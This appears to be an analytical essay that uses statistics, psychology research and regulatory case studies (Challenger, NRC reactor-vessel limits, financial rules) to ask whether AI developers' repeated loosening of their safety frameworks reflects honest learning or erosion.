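The prediction about tightening fits better. A quarter of the changes to existing commitments tightened them, more than the 17% expected under the model. Google DeepMind's latest revision tightened more than it loosened. At the other extreme, only two of the 32 changes in OpenAI's 2025 revision tightened commitments, but that is a single document and its changes may have had a common cause.

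Developers' uncertainty has clearly not fallen to a thirty-second of what it was. In 2026 Anthropic was finding it harder to rule out that a model had crossed its research threshold, and METR could estimate the company's speed-up only within a wide range. A developer that has learned only a little has less reason to loosen. If each round of learning cuts the deviation by a tenth instead of a half, the same calculation gives a 65% chance of loosening each time and an 11% chance of loosening five times in a row.

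The model also assumes that what the developer is learning about stays the same. A reactor will produce the same power next year, but an AI developer will be selling a different AI model. If each new generation brings back all the uncertainty that learning removed, the margin never shrinks, and an honest developer loosens only when its estimate of the risk falls, which is half the time. If the expected risk also rises by 0.5 between revisions, the developer should loosen only 28% of the time.

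This objection applies to some commitments more than others. A capability threshold is conditional on what a model can do, so stronger models will cross it more often without anyone changing it. The uncertainty about where to set it may be fairly stable. For example, experiments can settle whether a model that does well on a set of biology questions can help a novice in a laboratory, and the answer may still hold for the next model. The right interval between tests, however, depends on how much a model can improve in that time. Faster progress is a reason to test more often or keep a larger buffer, but Anthropic's 2024 revision lengthened the interval and reduced the buffer.

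Many commitments have no margin to shrink. Rules on governance, disclosure and outside involvement account for nearly a third of all the changes Zhu recorded, including additions. Learning that a risk is smaller than feared might justify fewer reports about it. But a developer's promise to let outsiders test its models mainly protects against the developer's own errors of judgement, so more confidence in that judgement is a poor reason to drop the promise.

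### What five loosenings out of five are worth

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the evidence under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second. Suppose each revision by a developer whose policy is eroding has a 90% chance of loosening it. The probability that five out of five revisions loosen the policy is then 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The table compares this probability with those for several kinds of honest developer.

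| Honest developer | Chance of loosening each time | Chance of five in a row | Ratio in favour of erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, halves its uncertainty each time | 0.83 | 0.39 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Cautious, cuts its uncertainty by a tenth each time | 0.65 | 0.11 | 5 to 1 |
| Slow to adjust, repeats its last direction 70% of the time | 0.50 at first, then 0.70 | 0.12 | 5 to 1 |
| As likely to tighten as to loosen (a fair coin) | 0.50 | 0.03 | 19 to 1 |
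| Cautious, but faces new uncertainty and rising risk | 0.28 | 0.002 | 330 to 1 |

Someone who began by thinking erosion and honest revision equally likely would be 95% sure of erosion after comparing it with the fair coin, but only 60% sure after comparing it with the cautious learner in the top row. Critics and defenders of a developer can therefore reach very different conclusions from the same five revisions without either side reasoning badly, because they disagree about what an honest developer would have done.

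The 90% figure is an assumption, but changing it makes little difference at the top of the table. Even if the developer always loosened its commitments, five revisions would raise the ratio against the cautious learner only to about 2.6 to 1, which is the maximum for any level of bias.

A tightening is much more informative than a loosening. A cautious learner tightens 17% of the time and an eroding policy 10%, so each tightening multiplies the ratio by about 0.58, while each loosening multiplies it by only 1.09. It therefore takes roughly six loosenings to offset one tightening.

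Anthropic's policy shows both the use and the weakness of this calculation. The first five revisions come close to five loosenings out of five, if version 2.1, which moved both ways, counts as one. Version 3.2 then only tightened the policy. Including it lowers the ratio against the cautious learner from 1.5 to about 0.9, which very slightly favours honest learning, and the ratio against the fair coin from 19 to about 4. But version 3.2 gave an oversight body some new powers, while version 3.0 removed the promise to pause. The calculation gives these changes equal weight because it includes only their direction, though few people would think the first cancels the second.

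### Why 306 changes are not 306 pieces of evidence

If every change in Zhu's data were an independent observation, the data would be very strong evidence against a fair coin, which would produce 230 or more loosenings in 306 tosses less than once in a quadrillion attempts.

A single decision can alter many commitments at once, so the changes are not independent. When Anthropic decided in 2026 to stop promising things it thought only the whole industry could deliver, it dropped or weakened promises to pause training, to delete a model's weights in some circumstances and to reach certain security standards. Counting each of those changes separately is like asking five members of one household how they will vote and treating their answers as five independent opinions. Zhu warns that changes cluster within revisions, so tests on individual changes overstate their precision.

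One remedy is to count each revision once. Loosenings outnumbered tightenings in nine of Zhu's twelve. A sign test gives the probability of getting at least nine heads in twelve tosses of a fair coin. Of the 4,096 possible sequences, 299 meet that condition (220 with nine heads, 66 with ten, 12 with eleven and one with twelve), so the probability is 0.073. Researchers conventionally want a figure below 0.05 before they rule out chance, so the evidence is suggestive at most.

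The result is also fragile. One of the nine is a revision of xAI's draft that changed a single commitment, and leaving it out raises the probability to 0.11. Zhu separately traced a thirteenth revision, from version 3.0 to 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, which loosened four commitments and tightened none. Including it lowers the probability to 0.046. A result that one minor revision can move across the conventional 0.05 threshold shouldn't settle anything. If new commitments count as tightenings, six revisions mostly loosened commitments, five mostly tightened them and one did both equally, which is about what chance would produce.

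Even twelve may be too high a count, because four of the revisions are xAI's and two each are Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's. Grouping them by company leaves seven observations. Six of the companies mostly loosened their commitments, and Meta was the exception. If each company were equally likely to loosen or tighten, the probability of at least six out of seven loosening would be 0.063. The companies also read and borrow from one another's frameworks, so even these seven observations are not fully independent.

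We can't rule out that revisions are as likely to tighten commitments as to loosen them, but that doesn't show that they are. Twelve revisions are too few to detect anything but a very strong tendency. Equal odds are also the wrong standard for a developer that started out cautious. If each revision had an 83% chance of being a loosening, as in the margin model, we would see nine or more loosenings out of twelve about 87% of the time. The direction of the revisions is what we would expect from developers that began with strict rules and learned quickly. The main reason to doubt that explanation is how little their uncertainty has shrunk.

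### Direction and motive

Fifty independent revisions that nearly all loosened the rules, with no sign that anyone had learned anything, would be much stronger evidence of erosion. They would establish that the rules had become weaker than the evidence justified, but not why. A developer that talks itself into each change and one that openly matches its competitors might both loosen their rules 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio between these two explanations, based on the direction of the revisions, would then be exactly 1 after five revisions or fifty.

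Augenblick and Rabin mention a variant of their test that could probably detect motivated beliefs better. It checks whether a person's estimates keep drifting towards a value the person is known to favour. For a company with a model to sell, that value is easy to guess, but outsiders don't have the company's estimates. If developers published a probability of serious harm with every revision, for enough risks and over enough years, someone could test whether those figures fell towards an acceptable level more often than they should. Such a drift would still not show whether the cause was wishful thinking or deliberate understatement.

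In his essay, Yudkowsky describes Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of many women accused of witchcraft. If an accused woman fled, her accusers took it as proof of guilt, and if she stayed, they decided that the devil had held her back. Spee could see the fault because he had observed many cases and knew that the accusers concluded she was guilty either way. Someone who followed a single trial would have heard only one of the two arguments, and it might have sounded reasonable.

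Readers of a safety framework can usually see that a developer loosened a rule after a reassuring test result, but not whether the developer would have dismissed an alarming result as a flawed experiment. Cases where a developer did get alarming results are therefore more useful for judging motive. One example is OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after poor alignment tests.

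## How can well-meaning people loosen a rule every time?

A company can repeatedly loosen its rules without anyone deciding to be careless. Staff may check bad news more carefully than good news, compare each new rule only with the one before it, or treat every launch that ends well as proof that the precautions were excessive. They may also judge every proposal fairly and still loosen most of the time, because hardly anyone complains about a rule that is too lenient. The first three explanations rely on psychological findings, some of which have not held up. The fourth is mostly arithmetic, and fairly mild assumptions are enough to produce a record like the one Zhu found.

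### Checking bad news harder than good

The psychologist Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people can't believe whatever they like. Someone who wants a conclusion to be true tries to build a case for it that would convince a neutral observer, and gives up if the case is too weak. The bias enters while they gather evidence. A student who wants to expect good grades may remember past successes more readily than past failures, without noticing that a different wish would have brought different memories to mind. Because the case contains real evidence, the conclusion feels objective.

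On this account, people give up the conclusion they want when the evidence against it is strong enough. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra therefore doesn't show that its staff are free of the bias, because the alignment results may have been too bad to explain away.

Well-meaning people can still engage in motivated reasoning. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, treat the desire to be accurate and the desire for a particular answer as separate, so one person can have both strongly. They also suggest that people are most prone to motivated reasoning when a conclusion bears on their sense of who they are. If someone joined an AI company because it seemed the responsible one, a test suggesting that its safeguards are inadequate threatens their self-image as well as the release date.

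Peter Ditto and David Lopez published the best-known experiments on uneven scrutiny in 1992. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes one in which people put saliva on a strip of paper that would supposedly show whether they had a dangerous enzyme deficiency. The researchers told some of them that the strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, and others that it would turn green if they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. People who had been told that no change meant illness waited much longer to accept the result, were more likely to repeat the test, and rated it as less accurate.

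Ditto and Lopez also gave people unflattering information about a student, one piece at a time, and asked them to judge the student's intelligence. They could stop when they had made up their minds. People who disliked the student stopped early, while people who liked the student kept looking for something good.

The two groups differed in when they stopped looking, and that alone can distort a result. Suppose an evaluation has a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model each time it is run. A team repeats the evaluation after an alarming result but accepts the first reassuring one, so it could truthfully report that it had investigated every alarm. If the errors are independent, the team will clear a dangerous model 36% of the time if it allows one repeat and 49% if it allows two.

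Ditto and Lopez repeated the medical experiment with variations, but it appears that independent researchers have not replicated it in a large study. That is a reason for caution, because about half of the social science findings retested in large projects did not replicate.

Kunda's review also covers experiments in which people expected to justify their judgements to others. They reasoned more carefully, but only if they knew they would have to do so before they saw the evidence. A safety team that starts thinking about its public explanation after the results are in may therefore make the same decision it would have made anyway, with a better-written defence.

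### Small steps

People accept misconduct more easily when it grows gradually, according to *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009). In the first experiment, 76 people played a role like an auditor's. They saw pictures of a jar holding about $10 in pennies, each with an estimate of the amount, and approved or rejected each estimate. To approve one, they signed a statement that they believed it was within 10% of the truth. They earned 4% of each estimate they approved, but a computer checked one in ten and fined them $5 if the estimate was too far off.

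One group saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, then a jump to about $14. The other saw estimates rise by about 40 cents a round until they reached the same level. In the last six rounds both groups saw identical estimates, and the gradual group approved 52% of them, compared with 24% for the abrupt group. Money can't explain the difference, since both groups could expect to earn 56 cents for approving a $14 estimate, less an average of 50 cents in fines. In a second experiment, 74 people went through the same process and then estimated the contents of the jar themselves. The gradual group's estimates averaged $11.14 and the abrupt group's $10.23, which suggests that the gradual rise changed what people believed as well as what they would approve.

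There is now little reason to rely on these results. In February 2025, Bazerman reported that a direct replication of one representative study had failed, and withdrew support for the paper's claims. The statement appeared on Many Co-Authors, a project in which Francesca Gino's collaborators report who handled the data in their joint papers. Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four experiments, and Bazerman never had the raw files. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation into other papers found research misconduct, which Gino denies.

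Big Think describes a similar experiment on people's own cheating. Among participants who could first cheat for small sums, 60% cheated in the final round, which paid $2.50 a problem. Only about 30% did so among those who had no chance to cheat in the first two rounds. But the first group also had two rounds to learn that cheating worked, which may matter more than the size of the steps. In *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, Bartoš analysed 286 results from 99 articles in the wider literature and found a low expected replication rate and signs that many studies had gone unpublished.

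The largest changes to safety frameworks also don't look like small steps. OpenAI loosened 30 commitments in one document, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in a single revision.

Changelogs compare each version with the last one, so readers don't see how much the rule has loosened in total. If five revisions each cut the required testing by a fifth, each changelog will show a modest reduction, but only about a third of the original testing will remain.

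### Success mistaken for safety

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets because the rubber O-rings that sealed it had failed in the cold. NASA had known for years that gas was damaging these rings. The design did not allow for any damage, but engineers found some after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They measured it, tested how much damage a ring could take, and concluded that they had an ample safety margin. As shuttles kept returning safely, the engineers came to expect the damage. In 1985, after gas had burned right through a ring in one joint, NASA imposed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for every flight that followed.

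The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), calls this the normalization of deviance. People depart from their original standard, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes the standard by which they judge the next one. Vaughan concluded from the records that managers had mostly followed the rules, with formal reviews and real engineering analysis at each step. She had expected to find that they broke safety rules to keep to a schedule.

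Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, criticized the reasoning more harshly. When engineers could not certify a flight in time under the original criteria, he wrote, "subtly, and often with apparently logical arguments, the criteria are altered". NASA had claimed a safety factor of three because gas had eroded a ring only a third of the way to the depth at which it would fail. Feynman answered that the rings should not have eroded at all. If a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under a load it should carry undamaged, the bridge has no safety factor.

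The successful flights were also weak evidence. Shuttles had flown 24 times before the accident. Feynman reported that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. If the engineers were right, there was still a 79% chance that all 24 flights would return safely, so the safe returns gave little reason to favor the managers' estimate.

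The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting for warmer weather. Managers asked for proof that the cold was dangerous, although NASA normally demanded proof that a launch was safe. The engineers couldn't supply it, partly because they were comparing only the flights with damaged rings, which showed no clear link between damage and temperature. Including the undamaged flights would have revealed one. The commission later found that all four launches with joints at 63°F (17°C) or colder had damaged rings, compared with three of the twenty warmer ones.

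AI developers have released many models without a catastrophe, but this is even weaker evidence of safety than the shuttle's record, because the next model will be more capable. Years without an attack are little evidence about a model that can help a weapons maker if none of the earlier ones could. OpenAI recognized this in 2025 when it attributed its safe record to its models' limitations. Anthropic's testing deadline is the closest parallel to the O-rings. The company missed the deadline with little apparent harm and then extended it, though it also had a better reason for the change.

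We can't judge from Challenger alone how often this kind of reasoning goes wrong. Engineers accept unexpected wear in all complex machines, and most of it is harmless. Researchers mainly study the cases that end in disaster, which makes the practice look more dangerous than it is.

### When nobody complains about a lenient rule

Suppose everyone at a company judges evidence perfectly. Its safety framework has 40 rules, of which 20 are about right, 10 are too strict and 10 are too lenient. The company reviews only the rules that somebody complains about. Staff complain mostly about rules that get in their way, so the reviewers see 6 of the rules that are about right, 8 that are too strict and only 1 that is too lenient.

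The reviewers reject the six unjustified complaints, loosen eight rules and tighten one, so 89% of the changes are loosenings. Every change is correct, and none of the loosenings is erosion, because the evidence justifies each one. But the framework as a whole has become too lenient, with 2 rules that are too strict and 9 that are too lenient, because nobody proposed most of the corrections that would have tightened it.

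Fallible reviewers make this worse, even if they are unbiased. If they accept one of the six unjustified complaints, they loosen a rule that was fine. They can't make the opposite mistake, because nobody has asked them to tighten a rule that was fine.

The table shows what happens if perfect reviewers hold two more reviews and staff report the remaining problems at the same rates. The fractions are averages.

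| Review | Loosened | Tightened | Loosened, as a share of changes | Still too strict | Still too lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 1 | 89% | 2 | 9 |
| Second | 1.6 | 0.9 | 64% | 0.4 | 8.1 |
| Third | 0.3 | 0.8 | 28% | 0.1 | 7.3 |

By the third review, the company has almost run out of rules that are too strict, and most of its changes tighten rules. One-sided complaints can therefore explain a long run of loosenings only if people keep finding more rules that are too strict. This happens when models become capable enough to reach thresholds that previously had no practical effect. Anthropic's 2025 change to its rule on insiders may be an example.

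If a framework began with equal numbers of rules that were too strict and rules that were too lenient, and staff reported the strict ones three times as often, 75% of the resulting changes would be loosenings. This would match Zhu's figure without any bias in judgement. A three-to-one ratio seems modest for companies whose business is releasing models, though outsiders have no measurements of it. Staff do sometimes find a rule that is too lenient, as OpenAI's did with its old method of checking safeguards.

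### Different motives or different beliefs?

Kunda recorded an objection from the 1970s that psychologists have still not settled: people may draw self-serving conclusions because these seem more plausible given what they already believe. Ditto and Lopez's participants wanted to be healthy, but most also had good reason to think they were, and a surprising test result deserves a second look. By the time Edwards and Smith (1996) studied how people evaluate arguments, psychologists widely accepted that people scrutinize an argument more when it conflicts with their prior beliefs, which they can do without wanting a particular conclusion.

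Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand raised this objection to experiments on political bias in 2020. In a common design, researchers show everyone the same study but vary its conclusion, and people rate the study more highly when it favours their own side. But people on opposite sides also believe different things about the facts, so varying the conclusion changes both how welcome and how surprising the study is. Random assignment doesn't solve this, because the researchers don't assign people's beliefs.

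Ditto (2019), in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, had already answered an earlier version of the objection, partly by arguing that most scientists and laypeople consider such studies demonstrations of bias. That is a weak defence, because the dispute is about whether they are right. Ditto's better argument was that the studies in question were among the least open to the alternative explanation. In 2025, Hutmacher and colleagues still listed the problem among the field's open questions.

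The same ambiguity arises when we judge a company. Suppose a safety team thinks there is a 5% chance that its new model is dangerous, while a critic puts the chance at 50%. The model then fails an evaluation that flags 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones. By Bayes' rule, the critic's estimate should rise to 80% and the team's to 17%. The team has good reason to suspect a false alarm and look for flaws in the test. Had the model passed, the team's estimate would have fallen to 1.3%, and it would have had little reason to investigate. An outsider would see the uneven scrutiny that motivated reasoning predicts, although the team had no preference about the answer.

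How hard the team should check each result also depends on how much harm an error would do. Suppose a needless delay does 1 unit of harm and the release of a dangerous model does 100. After an alarm, there is an 83% chance that the model is safe, so the expected harm from trusting the alarm is 0.83. After a pass, there is a 1.3% chance that the model is dangerous, so the expected harm from trusting the pass is 1.3. If a second check is equally likely to catch either error, the team should check a pass harder than an alarm. This holds whenever a dangerous release does more than about 64 times as much harm as a needless delay, and a company whose framework concerns thousands of deaths should presumably accept that the harm is that much greater.

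Honest beliefs can therefore explain why a team doubts an alarming result, but they don't justify accepting a reassuring one without a similar check. An outsider can criticize this uneven scrutiny without knowing what caused it. The team may also need to defend its 5% estimate, which it could have reached through motivated reasoning a year earlier.

Motive is easiest to detect when people hope for one answer and expect another. Suppose that in early 2026 Anthropic's staff expected a model to cross the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher soon, but hoped it wouldn't. They would have looked hardest at evidence that a model had fallen short if they mainly questioned surprising results, but at evidence that it had crossed the threshold if they mainly questioned unwelcome ones. Records of which tests they repeated could show which kind of result they questioned more.

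### What former staff can add

Employees may have seen such decisions being made, and several left AI companies in 2026 with public criticisms. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February with a letter about how hard it was, personally and within the organization, to let values govern actions. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September and warned that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Digital Market Reports wrote that by early October David Robinson had quit OpenAI and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

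Robinson's criticism deserves some extra weight because Robinson had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, which outsiders depend on. Sharma's letter is the closest to Kunda's account because it describes pressure on sincere people. But criticisms this general are about equally consistent with motivated reasoning, deliberate risk-taking and one-sided review.

People who leave in protest are not typical of a company's staff. Even a company that judged evidence well would lose some critics and keep the people who thought it careful. Former staff have a reason to justify leaving, and current staff, who often own shares, have a reason to think well of their employer. A sincere denial of motivated reasoning from current staff is weak evidence, because people seldom notice it in themselves.

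Specific, dated testimony would be much more useful. A former employee might reveal that a team repeated its tests only after alarming results, or that managers never discussed a proposal to tighten a rule.

Resignations can also make the next review more one-sided, because the people who leave over safety are probably the most likely to report a rule that is too lenient. In the 40-rule example, only one such rule reached the reviewers. If the person who reported it had already resigned, the reviewers would have loosened eight rules and tightened none, still without misjudging any rule they reviewed.

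## What happened when regulators kept relaxing their rules?

Public regulators revise safety rules too, and they usually have to explain the changes in more detail than an AI developer does. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, relaxed several limits as the country's reactors aged, and in 2011 journalists accused it of bending its rules to suit the industry. Its calculations and replies to comments are public, so outsiders can check the accusation. The evidence for the most criticized change, which allowed the steel in reactors to become more brittle, is better than the journalists suggested, though less evidence supported some of the other changes.

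### What counts as capture?

Critics of a regulator that keeps relaxing its rules often accuse it of regulatory capture, which means it has come to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its best-known form in 1971, arguing that industries acquire regulation and that it is "designed and operated primarily for" their benefit. Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in that article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Stigler's examples were mostly rules that were too strict, such as licences that keep new competitors out of an occupation.

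Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, add a form they call corrosive capture, in which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced. They think people allege capture far more often than they prove it. By their standard, anyone who makes the charge has to do three things:

1. Give an account of the public interest that evidence could show to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
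3. Show that the industry deliberately worked for the change, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

A company's motive to influence its regulator doesn't prove regulatory capture, because nearly every regulated company has one. Gains to some companies don't prove it either, since a good rule can also leave some companies better off. Carpenter and Moss give the example of an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that had created the railroads' regulator. Olney expected the regulator to take the railroads' view more and more as it got older. The letter records only one interested observer's prediction, though scholars have often cited it as evidence of capture.

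Critics also call repeated loosening a ratchet, meaning a change that is easy to make and hard to reverse. The term fits only if something makes it harder to tighten the rules again.

### The limits for ageing reactors

US reactors began with 40-year licences. By 2011 the NRC had extended the licences of 66 of the 104 reactors then operating by 20 years. In *Aging Nukes (Part-1)*, an Associated Press investigation, Donn (2011) reported that when parts in older reactors stopped meeting a standard, industry and government studies repeatedly found the standard "unnecessarily conservative" and the NRC loosened it, which kept the reactors within the rules. Several engineers and former regulators independently called this "sharpening the pencil", meaning adjusting the assumptions until the calculation gave the right answer.

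The main example was the steel vessel that holds the reactor core. Neutrons from the core slowly make the steel brittle. In some emergencies, cold water floods the hot vessel while the pressure inside is still high, or the pressure rises again soon afterwards. The inner wall then cools and shrinks faster than the steel behind it. This pulls open any crack near the surface and could split a brittle vessel. Engineers express the brittleness as a reference temperature, which rises as the steel becomes more brittle. If a vessel is expected to exceed the NRC's limit on this temperature, the plant's operator must reduce the radiation reaching the vessel, modify the plant or justify continued operation with a special analysis.

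Donn reported that the NRC had raised the limit to 50% and then 78% above the original. Those percentages fit limits of 200°F, 300°F and 356°F, but 300°F was the 1985 limit for welds running around the vessel, while 356°F is the newer limit for its plates. The table compares limits for the same parts, using the current text of *Alternate fracture toughness requirements for protection against pressurized thermal shock events* in the Code of Federal Regulations.

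| Part of the vessel | 1985 limit | 2010 alternative, walls up to 9.5 inches | 2010 alternative, walls of 10.5 to 11.5 inches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plates | 270°F | 356°F | 293°F |
| Welds running up the vessel | 270°F | 269°F | 222°F |
| Welds running around the vessel | 300°F | 312°F | 269°F |

The limit for plates rose by at most 32%, and some of the others fell, but comparing the limits makes the change look smaller than it was. Under the 1985 rule, a plant adds a margin for uncertainty to its estimate before comparing it with the limit. The 2010 formula has no such margin, so the same steel tends to get a lower figure, and a limit of 269°F can be more lenient than one of 270°F. A more useful comparison is how likely a vessel is to crack under each rule.

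The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) replied to the Associated Press a day later in *NRC Ensures Public Safety Through Rigorous Oversight* (2011). It said that it revises standards when new information arrives, that this can mean strengthening them, and that the cost to operators plays no part in important safety decisions. The statement did not discuss the vessel limit. The NRC had already defended the change to that limit in the rule itself, *Alternate Fracture Toughness Requirements for Protection Against Pressurized Thermal Shock Events* (2010). Its research had found that a shock was much less likely to crack a vessel than previously estimated, so the old limits were stricter than necessary.

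### Did the evidence justify the new vessel limit?

The 1985 limits came from computer models built early in that decade and a judgement that a 5 in a million chance each year of a vessel cracking right through was acceptable. Dickson, Kirk and Santos (2003) explain in *Latest Results of the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission Pressurized Thermal Shock* that the models were cautious. The models assumed that all the steel around the core was as brittle as the worst piece, and that every flaw was at the inner surface, where a sudden chill does the most damage.

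Researchers later examined material from real vessels, cutting some of it up. They found many more flaws than the old models had assumed, but all of them were buried inside the metal. Dickson and colleagues put these measurements into a new model, along with better data on how steel ages and how plants behave in an emergency. At the old limit of 270°F, they calculated a yearly risk of 0.5 in a million for Palisades, 0.07 in a million for Oconee and 0.007 in a million for Beaver Valley. These risks are between 10 and about 700 times lower than the 1985 estimate.

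The NRC had this evidence years before it changed the rule, and the evidence was about the specific limit it changed. The measurements could also have been unfavorable to the industry, and the number of flaws was.

The new rule lowered the accepted chance of a crack from 5 in a million a year to 1 in a million. The NRC therefore allowed more brittle steel but set a stricter limit on the risk. The actual risk could still go up, because the new calculations put the risk at the old temperature limit at only 0.5 in a million, even for Palisades. The old limit had left a larger safety margin than anyone had known, and the new rule let plants use some of it.

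Several other details favour the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Its *Technical Basis for Revision of the Pressurized Thermal Shock (PTS) Screening Limit* suggested that the results, if confirmed, could justify a "significant relaxation, or perhaps elimination" of the limit. The NRC kept a limit and required any plant that used the new one to inspect its vessel for flaws. Industry commenters asked the NRC to drop the checks that compare predicted brittleness with measurements from steel samples. It strengthened them instead, because some data suggested that heavily irradiated steel might age faster than the model predicted.

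Parts of the record also support the journalists' reading. The project aimed to find out whether better technology could justify a looser rule, and the nuclear industry took part. Dickson and colleagues noted that a relaxation could have "profound implications" for renewing licences. No vessel was expected to exceed the old limit within its first 40 years, but several were getting close and others would probably exceed it during an extension. All 59 comments on the proposed rule came from the industry. Donn also quotes a 1999 NRC review that linked interest in less conservative calculations to financial pressure on the plants.

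An NRC spokesman, asked about that pressure, told Donn that motives are irrelevant if a technology works. But motives matter for a whole set of rules because they affect which rules get a second look, even though hoping for a result doesn't make the calculation behind a single limit wrong. The NRC said that cost played no part in its safety decisions, yet it cited a lighter burden on plants as a reason for the 2010 rule change. Both statements could be true if cost determined what the NRC studied and evidence determined what it concluded. The rules as a whole could then become too lenient even if every change was correct, as in the earlier example of a company that reviews only the rules its staff complain about.

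Donn found that no official body had recently studied how often ageing parts failed across the industry and how those failures together affected safety. One would want such a study before trusting a long series of separate relaxations. But the Associated Press looked mainly for rules that the NRC had loosened and did not count those it had tightened.

### A weaker case and a procedural ratchet

The NRC had less evidence when it changed the rule on steam generator tubes, which carry radioactive water and had begun to corrode in large numbers. Under the standard, no crack could go more than 40% of the way through a tube's wall. In 1995, NRC staff offered an alternative that let reactors keep running if the tubes passed a remote electrical test. According to the agency's advisory committee, the staff acknowledged that the test might miss cracks of "objectionable depth". The staff had also warned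 that crack depth was hard to measure.

The NRC argued that any radiation from burst tubes would be confined. Joe Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer who objected at the time, later called this "wishful thinking" and told Donn that admitting the problem would have meant shutting down many reactors. Anthropic's removal of its 6× buffer has the same weakness, since Anthropic conceded that it couldn't measure how much margin it had.

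The NRC's procedures can also make loosening easier than tightening. When it imposes a new requirement on existing plants, it normally has to prepare a backfit analysis, which weighs the extra safety against the cost. It did not prepare one for the 2010 vessel rule because the rule was optional. A plant will choose an alternative limit only if it benefits, so optional rules work better for loosening than for tightening. The NRC can still tighten a limit quickly, as it did when it restored Fort Calhoun's old power limit within a week, but the plant's owner had requested that change.

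Both vessel rules were still in force in July 2026. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Regulatory Guidance and Technical Basis on the Alternate Pressurized Thermal Shock Rule* (2018) announced an approved method for meeting the newer one. In 2025 the commission issued a notice about a petition on how plants should calculate brittleness, so people still question the method.

Experience is unlikely to settle whether the new calculations are right. If all 104 reactors operating in 2011 had run exactly at the new risk limit, we would expect about one cracked vessel every 10,000 years, so decades without one are very weak evidence. Inspections and steel samples are more informative. But the Associated Press reported in the Daily Herald that industry experts warned the supply of samples, which builders placed inside the vessels decades ago, is dwindling.

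### When rules only get stricter

In *Going by the Book* (1982), Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan described the opposite ratchet, in which rules tend to accumulate. An official who relaxes a rule gets the blame if an accident follows, but the costs of a needlessly strict rule are spread across many companies and customers, and hardly anyone traces them to the official who kept it. Agencies therefore add rules after accidents and rarely remove old ones. Some US environmental laws also forbid regulators to weaken certain limits.

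Reversing the earlier example of a company with 40 rules shows this. If the reviewers hear about eight rules that are too lenient and only one that is too strict, 89% of their changes will tighten a rule. Each change will be correct, but the rules as a whole will end up too strict.

The vessel limit partly fits Bardach and Kagan's account. For 25 years, the NRC kept limits based on models from the early 1980s. When it had better models, it added a second rule and left the first in place. An agency that fears blame should need strong pressure before it relaxes anything, but that pressure could come from good evidence or from a determined industry, and we can't tell which from the direction of the change.

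Whether safety rules keep loosening or keep tightening depends on who bears the consequences when they are too strict or too lenient. A nuclear regulator loses no revenue when a reactor shuts down, and it can expect a public inquiry if one fails. An AI developer loses money as soon as a release is delayed, while much of the harm from a lenient rule would fall on other people. From incentives alone, we would therefore expect the developer to loosen its rules more than the regulator, even if both had the same evidence.

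### Financial rules in crisis and calm

Financial rules both tighten and loosen over time. The law professor John Coffee calls this pattern the Regulatory Sine Curve, and the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) sets out its stages. After a crisis, a politician wins support for a reform. Officials then implement it half-heartedly and enforce it weakly, and legislators eventually erode it. Coffee thinks few groups reliably defend protections against a general financial collapse. Even groups that normally speak for investors may side with the banks, because tighter rules can reduce lending and employment.

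Coffee found this pattern in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which followed the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, and in the Dodd-Frank Act, which followed the crash of 2008. Coffee (2018) traces the cycle back to the South Sea Bubble of 1720 and reports that by then the US had partly repealed Dodd-Frank or left it unimplemented. According to ProMarket, in early 2017, while the stock market was breaking records, the new administration had promised to roll back the act.

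A booming market is poor evidence that the rules are too strict. The rules may be one reason the market is stable, and markets have often looked healthy shortly before a crash. Regulators sometimes relax rules in bad times too. In the 1980s, US regulators relaxed accounting rules for savings and loan associations while many of these lenders were failing.

European regulators did not loosen their rules in a similar way. They had been through the same crisis and watched the same recovery, so if experience had shown that the new rules were excessive, they could have learned it too. The difference suggests that politics influenced the American loosening more than evidence did. It doesn't prove this, because Europe's banks and laws are different, and European regulators may have been slower to correct rules that were too strict.

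Coffee's cycle depends on a crisis to restore the rules. Financial systems have recovered from many crises, but AI safety frameworks are meant to prevent catastrophes that could be much harder to recover from. A developer that loosened its rules in quiet periods and tightened them only after disasters would defeat the purpose of its framework, even if the rules were about right on average.

### What identified capture?

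Carpenter and Moss name one American case that comes close to meeting their standard. The now-defunct Civil Aeronautics Board controlled which airlines could enter the market, and critics widely argued that its rules did not serve the public. In 1975 a senior antitrust official told the Senate that regulators had generally used their discretion to favour the companies they were supposed to regulate. Carpenter and Moss still think the third part of the proof is missing, because it remains unclear how far the airlines' deliberate efforts produced the policy.

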